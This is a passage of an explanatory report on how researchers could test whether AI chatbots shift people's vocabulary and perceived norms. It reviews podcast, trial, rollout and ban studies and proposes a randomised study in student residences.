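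People can also influence AI, because developers train models on what people write. If people became more relaxed about snooping and wrote about it online, the next model could learn to call snooping common. Chatbots' replies and people's beliefs would then change together even if chatbots had influenced no one. If chatbots do influence people, a small change could grow as users repeat what they read and later models train on what those users write. A dated archive of chatbot replies would help to show whether replies or beliefs changed first, but replies could appear to change first if a model picked up a shift from online posts before a yearly survey recorded it.

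### ChatGPT's vocabulary in podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues faced the same problems in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024; July 2026 version), where they ask whether people now say the words that ChatGPT overuses.

They found those words by having early GPT models edit texts and comparing the results with the originals. *Delve* stood out most. When GPT-3.5 edited research abstracts, the odds that an abstract contained the word rose about 380-fold. The researchers then collected podcasts published from 2017 to April 2026. To avoid counting speakers who were reading out text written by ChatGPT, they kept only the 824,634 episodes that contained real dialogue and sounded unscripted.

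#### How a synthetic control works

Nobody can observe how often people would have said *delve* if ChatGPT had never come out. A synthetic control is an estimate of this, which the researchers built from other words:

1. They chose comparison words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They left out the 20 words closest in meaning to *delve*, because someone who says *delve* more may say *explore* less.
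2. From these they kept the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path to that of *delve* in the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They calculated the weighted average of these words that best matched the path of *delve* before the release.
4. They kept the same weights and calculated the average for the months after the release.
5. The gap between the actual use of *delve* and this average is the estimated effect.

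The table shows the idea with invented figures for the number of episodes in 10,000 that contain each word.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word under study | 10 | 11 | 12 | 18 |
| Comparison word A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Comparison word B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Synthetic control (half A, half B) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

The average of the two comparison words matches the word under study exactly in all three years before the release, though neither word does so alone. After the release, the average is 13 episodes in 10,000, which is the expected figure for the word under study. The estimated effect is therefore 5 episodes in 10,000, or 38% above the expected figure. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect at 6, because it would have included the existing upward trend.

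#### What happened to *delve*

In science and technology podcasts, use of *delve* was about 44% above its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after the release, with a plausible range of 22 to 63%. The gap was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, though the education result just missed the usual threshold for significance. Sports podcasts showed little sign of a rise.

Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with each of the 100 comparison words in place of *delve* to see how easily chance could produce such a gap. None departed as sharply from its own synthetic control, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. They also examined the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most. Use of 28 of them accelerated after the release, 13 of them clearly, and use of two clearly slowed.

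Other events also change vocabulary. In the same podcasts, *pandemic* and *vaccine* declined after 2022, and *gpu* and *python* rose with interest in machine learning. A search for every word whose use had changed would have included these too. Yakura and colleagues avoided this by using GPT's edits to choose which words to track.

ChatGPT could instead have picked up words that were already becoming popular. To check, the researchers tested 28 earlier months as if ChatGPT had been released in each one. On average, the words it overuses did not start spreading faster at those dates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) adds that training data does not explain why models overuse these words, and that the evidence points to training on human feedback. The overuse therefore seems to have begun with how companies trained the models.

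The synthetic control would be misleading if ChatGPT had also changed how often people say the comparison words, and Yakura and colleagues cannot rule this out. Their method of detecting unscripted speech was about 90% accurate, so some scripted episodes probably remain. The guests may also have changed. If technology podcasts invited more academics after ChatGPT's release, academic words would have become more common even if no speaker had changed vocabulary. The rise remained when the researchers removed the channels that used *delve* most, but this does not fully rule out a change in guests.

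*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in words associated with LLMs, in 22.1 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts. Because both studies cover this kind of podcast, a change in guests could have affected both results.

#### The experiment

The podcasts don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT. A speaker could have picked up *delve* from an AI-written email or from a colleague. To test whether a conversation with a chatbot is enough for someone to pick up a word, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a 12-round guessing game with one. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked the matching picture and then described it aloud. The researchers randomly gave some participants a chatbot that always said *mug*, for instance, and others one that always said *cup*.

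Participants used a word 61% of the time when the chatbot had used it, and 17% of the time when the chatbot had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for an imaginary future player, and the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

Because the words were random, existing habits and fashions cannot explain the difference. But the experiment followed people for only minutes, and people copy each other's words about as much in conversations without AI.

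#### Why a word is not a norm

People can say *delve* without believing that anyone expects them to, and Yakura and colleagues had no data on what speakers believed about others. Yakura told Communications of the ACM that shifts in language can reshape thinking and culture, but the podcast data and the guessing game did not test that claim. A closer test would check whether people who pick up a phrase such as "healthy boundaries" from a chatbot also come to think that more of their friends object to snooping.

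The later decline in *delve* looks more like a norm. Its use peaked around mid-2024, then fell 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a sample covering all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing, which would mean they cared what listeners thought. But newer models also use *delve* less, and GPT-5 uses it less than human writers do. Speakers may simply have come across the word less often, and nobody asked them why they stopped using it.

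A synthetic control for the norm against snooping would be hard to build. Surveys of perceived norms are rare, whereas Yakura and colleagues had monthly counts for the six years before ChatGPT's release. Comparison norms that AI does not affect would also be hard to find, because people ask chatbots about almost everything.

### A trial in which everyone used a chatbot

*Tailored to you* measured acceptability directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned 992 people to three groups, and each person talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group used an ordinary chatbot with no memory of earlier sessions, another used one that received summaries of earlier sessions, and the third used one that was given the participant's answers to a long questionnaire.

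Before and after the five days, participants rated how acceptable it was for people to use chatbots in four ways. The average rating rose for all four:

| It is acceptable to... | Average rise, all groups | Memory group compared with ordinary chatbot | Questionnaire group compared with ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek advice from AI | 0.17 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Seek care from AI | 0.45 | −0.18 | No clear difference |
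| Have friendships with AI | 0.47 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Share intimate information with AI | 0.74 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The first column of figures cannot show that using a chatbot made people more accepting, because every group used one. Five days is too short for much of a background trend, but the study itself could have changed the answers. People who were just paid to spend a week confiding in a chatbot may feel inconsistent if they then call it unacceptable. Answering the same questions twice can also change the answers, and the average includes only people who completed all five sessions. A group that discussed relationships with a person, or only answered the questions twice, would have helped separate these explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI in their three-week study, but they measured people's social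 lives and preferences for advice, not these norms.

The differences between groups are easier to interpret, because everyone completed the same surveys and only the version of the chatbot differed. By the end, people with personalised chatbots were less accepting of seeking advice from AI than people with the ordinary one. But these comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. Of the eight comparisons, only the memory group's result on advice (p = 0.003) would remain significant after a strict correction.

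Memory may not have caused that result, because the personalised chatbots also had longer instructions, which told them to match the user's tone, among other things. Participants in the memory group were already less willing to follow the chatbot's advice after the first session, during which it had nothing to remember. The researchers think the different instructions may explain this. A randomised comparison shows the effect of everything that differs between two versions, so an experiment about norms should keep the versions as similar as possible.

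### Designs for a decisive test

Researchers could randomise which people or communities get a chatbot, or what it says. They could also study a release or ban that someone else decided on.

| Design | What it can show | Who holds the data | Consent and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give or remove access at random | The effect of having a chatbot | Researchers hold the surveys and the company holds the conversations | Participants agree to the change in access and decide separately whether to share usage data |
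| Vary refusals or descriptions of others at random | The effect of one kind of reply compared with another | The company, or researchers who run their own chatbot | Participants agree to receive different versions and learn the details afterwards |
| Randomise whole schools or towns | The effect on a community, including people who don't use the chatbot | Schools or local authorities, researchers and the company | Institutions and individuals both agree, and minors may need a parent's permission |
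| Compare staggered releases or national restrictions | The effect of the release or ban in the places it reached | The company and whoever ran surveys before and after | Researchers assign nobody to anything, but they must still protect survey answers and usage records |

#### Random access

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, randomly assigning some to stop for 14 days and others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact.

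The study shows that randomly assigning people to go without AI is practical, but it also shows some of the problems that can arise. Among those who finished, about 19% of the 14-day group broke the rules, compared with 8% of the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), perhaps because they could earn a bonus of only $5.71, while the 14-day group could earn $80. All participants had said they would accept $40 a week to go without AI, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

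A similar trial could measure perceived norms, but it would measure the effect of losing AI together with the effect of asking other people instead. Some participants in the earlier trial asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks a friend about reading a partner's messages doesn't get the chatbot's reply and also sees the friend's reaction.

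Two weeks would probably be too short as well. If years of conversations had shifted a user's belief by 0.4 standard deviations and 5% of the shift faded each month without AI, two weeks would reverse only about 0.01 standard deviations. A trial that found no change would therefore be weak evidence that AI had not shifted the belief.

#### Random changes to replies

To learn whether a chatbot's refusals or claims about other people matter, researchers can give everyone a chatbot and vary only those replies. For example, every version could decline to help someone snoop on a partner, but one would give no reason, another would mention the partner's privacy, and a third would also give an accurate figure for how many people disapprove. This would isolate the effect of each addition, but it would not show whether using chatbots in general had changed the norm.

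AI companies could run such a test on a huge scale, since they hold the conversations and control the replies. But users who accept a service's terms have not thereby agreed to an experiment on their relationships. Their partners have not agreed to anything either, so no version of the chatbot should help a user get into someone's phone. Researchers who run their own chatbot can vary its replies without a company's permission, but they have to recruit users themselves.

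#### Whole communities

Randomising individuals can hide the spread of a norm. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' guesses about others by 4 points, and the users then shift the guesses of friends in the comparison group by 2 points. Researchers would measure an effect of only 2 points, the difference between the groups. If they randomise whole communities instead, most friends end up in the same group, so the comparison includes their shift too.

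Schools are a natural place to try this. Google DeepMind (2026) ran a randomised trial of a chatbot tutor with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. A norm study that randomised whole schools would need more than 12, because a scandal at one school about a couple's messages could change the average for half the trial.

Estonia has introduced AI on a larger scale, with all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students joining from the start, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Teachers received AI tools in August 2025. Students received a learning app in late January 2026, after a change in the law provided a legal basis for using AI in lessons. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial of the app's effect on learning, using students' chat logs. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes software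 that labels features of de-identified conversations. Similar software could count how often a chatbot made claims about other people, without researchers having to read private messages.

Including every school gave all students equal access, but it left no schools without the app for comparison. If a randomly chosen half of the schools had started six months earlier, researchers could have compared perceived norms between the two groups of students during those months. Even then, they would have measured the effect of this app, not of AI as a whole, because 64 to 90% of students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT.

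By March 2026, about 7,700 students, or nearly 40%, had activated the app. In trials with partial take-up, researchers usually estimate the effect of offering access and then divide it by the share who used it. An average effect of 2 points with 40% take-up would become 5 points per user. But this assumes the offer has no effect on people who don't use the app. If norms spread from users to classmates who don't use it, that assumption is false and the 5-point figure is wrong.

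#### Releases and bans

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the authorities banned it over data privacy. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban, which lasted about a month, to study software developers. It compared changes in their activity in Italy with changes in France and Portugal, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. For a norm, the calculation might look like this:

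effect = (change in Italy) − (change in France and Portugal)

If Italians' average guess of how many people in 100 object to snooping rose from 60 to 62, and the average guess in the other countries rose from 61 to 62, the estimated effect of the ban would be 1 point. This estimate is valid only if, without the ban, the average guess would have changed by the same amount in Italy as in the other countries.

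The Italian ban is a poor test of whether AI changes norms. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that developers' output fell only briefly, because users soon found ways around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, remained available. A month is also very little time for a norm to change, and the publicity about privacy could itself have changed how Italians felt about reading other people's messages. A staggered release would be a better test if the company chose the order at random and told researchers early enough to survey people before the release.

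#### Access to company data

European researchers may soon be able to get company data more easily. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, with compliance due by January 2027. The Act lets approved researchers request data from such services to study risks to society. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission's supervision develops.

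Counts of refusals by topic and country would help researchers study norms while revealing little about individuals. Full conversations are much more sensitive, since a user who asks about a partner's messages may paste them in. With either kind of data, researchers would still need a suitable comparison group to establish that AI caused a change.

### A study of snooping in 120 student residences

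One study could combine several of these designs. Student residences suit it because residents know each other, many are in relationships, and a hall provides a clear reference group. Researchers would recruit 120 halls on separate sites and first ask residents whether they think it is wrong to read a partner's messages. Suppose 75 in 100 say yes, but residents guess on average that only 60 would. The researchers would then randomly assign 40 halls to each of three groups:

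- **Chatbot with figures.** It gives relationship advice and, when the subject is a partner's phone, reports how many residents in the hall called snooping wrong.
- **Chatbot without figures.** It gives the same advice but makes no claims about other people.
- **No study chatbot.** Residents only answer the surveys.

In the first two groups, the researchers would offer the chatbot to a random half of each hall's residents for six months within one academic year. Users would have one short conversation a week on a set topic. The topic would be privacy between partners once a month, because few users would raise it often enough unprompted. Neither version would help anyone read a partner's messages. The researchers would use one fixed model throughout, so it could not learn from the students or change with a company update.

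The main outcome would be each resident's guess about how many of 100 people in the hall would call snooping wrong, with a prize for accurate guesses. Interviewers would ask in person, with phones put away. They would also ask what residents themselves thought of snooping and whether anyone had recently objected to it in front of them.

The most important comparison would be among residents who never received the offer. If their guesses rose more in halls where the chatbot gave figures than in halls where it gave none, the information would have spread beyond the chatbot's users.

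| Result after six months | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Guesses change equally in all three groups of halls | Something other than the study chatbots caused the change |
| Guesses change equally in both chatbot groups, but not in the halls without one | Conversations about relationships had an effect, but the figures added nothing |
| The figures change guesses only among residents offered the chatbot | Users' beliefs changed, but the change did not spread |
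| The figures also change guesses among residents not offered it | The AI shifted the perceived norm in the hall |

With 50 interviews per hall among residents who had not received the offer, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 3 points between two groups of halls, under reasonable assumptions about how much guesses vary. An estimated difference close to zero would rule out a shift of more than about 2 points. That would be evidence against the idea that a chatbot's description of others changes a norm beyond its own users, at least over six months. The researchers should publish this criterion before they begin, so that they can't later treat a change in users' own opinions as success.

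The university would hold the conversations, remove names and delete the text once software had labelled it. Users would agree in advance to receive one of several versions. Afterwards, they would learn how the versions differed and could withdraw their data. Participants in the Google DeepMind trial had the same right, and one used it. Residents without the chatbot would agree only to the surveys. The chatbot would reject screenshots because they could add a partner's messages to the research data without the partner's consent.

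A positive result would not show that commercial chatbots have already changed the norm, since they rarely have accurate figures for a user's hall. It also would not show that a conversation works better than a poster. The researchers could test that by adding a fourth group of halls and putting up posters there with the same figures.
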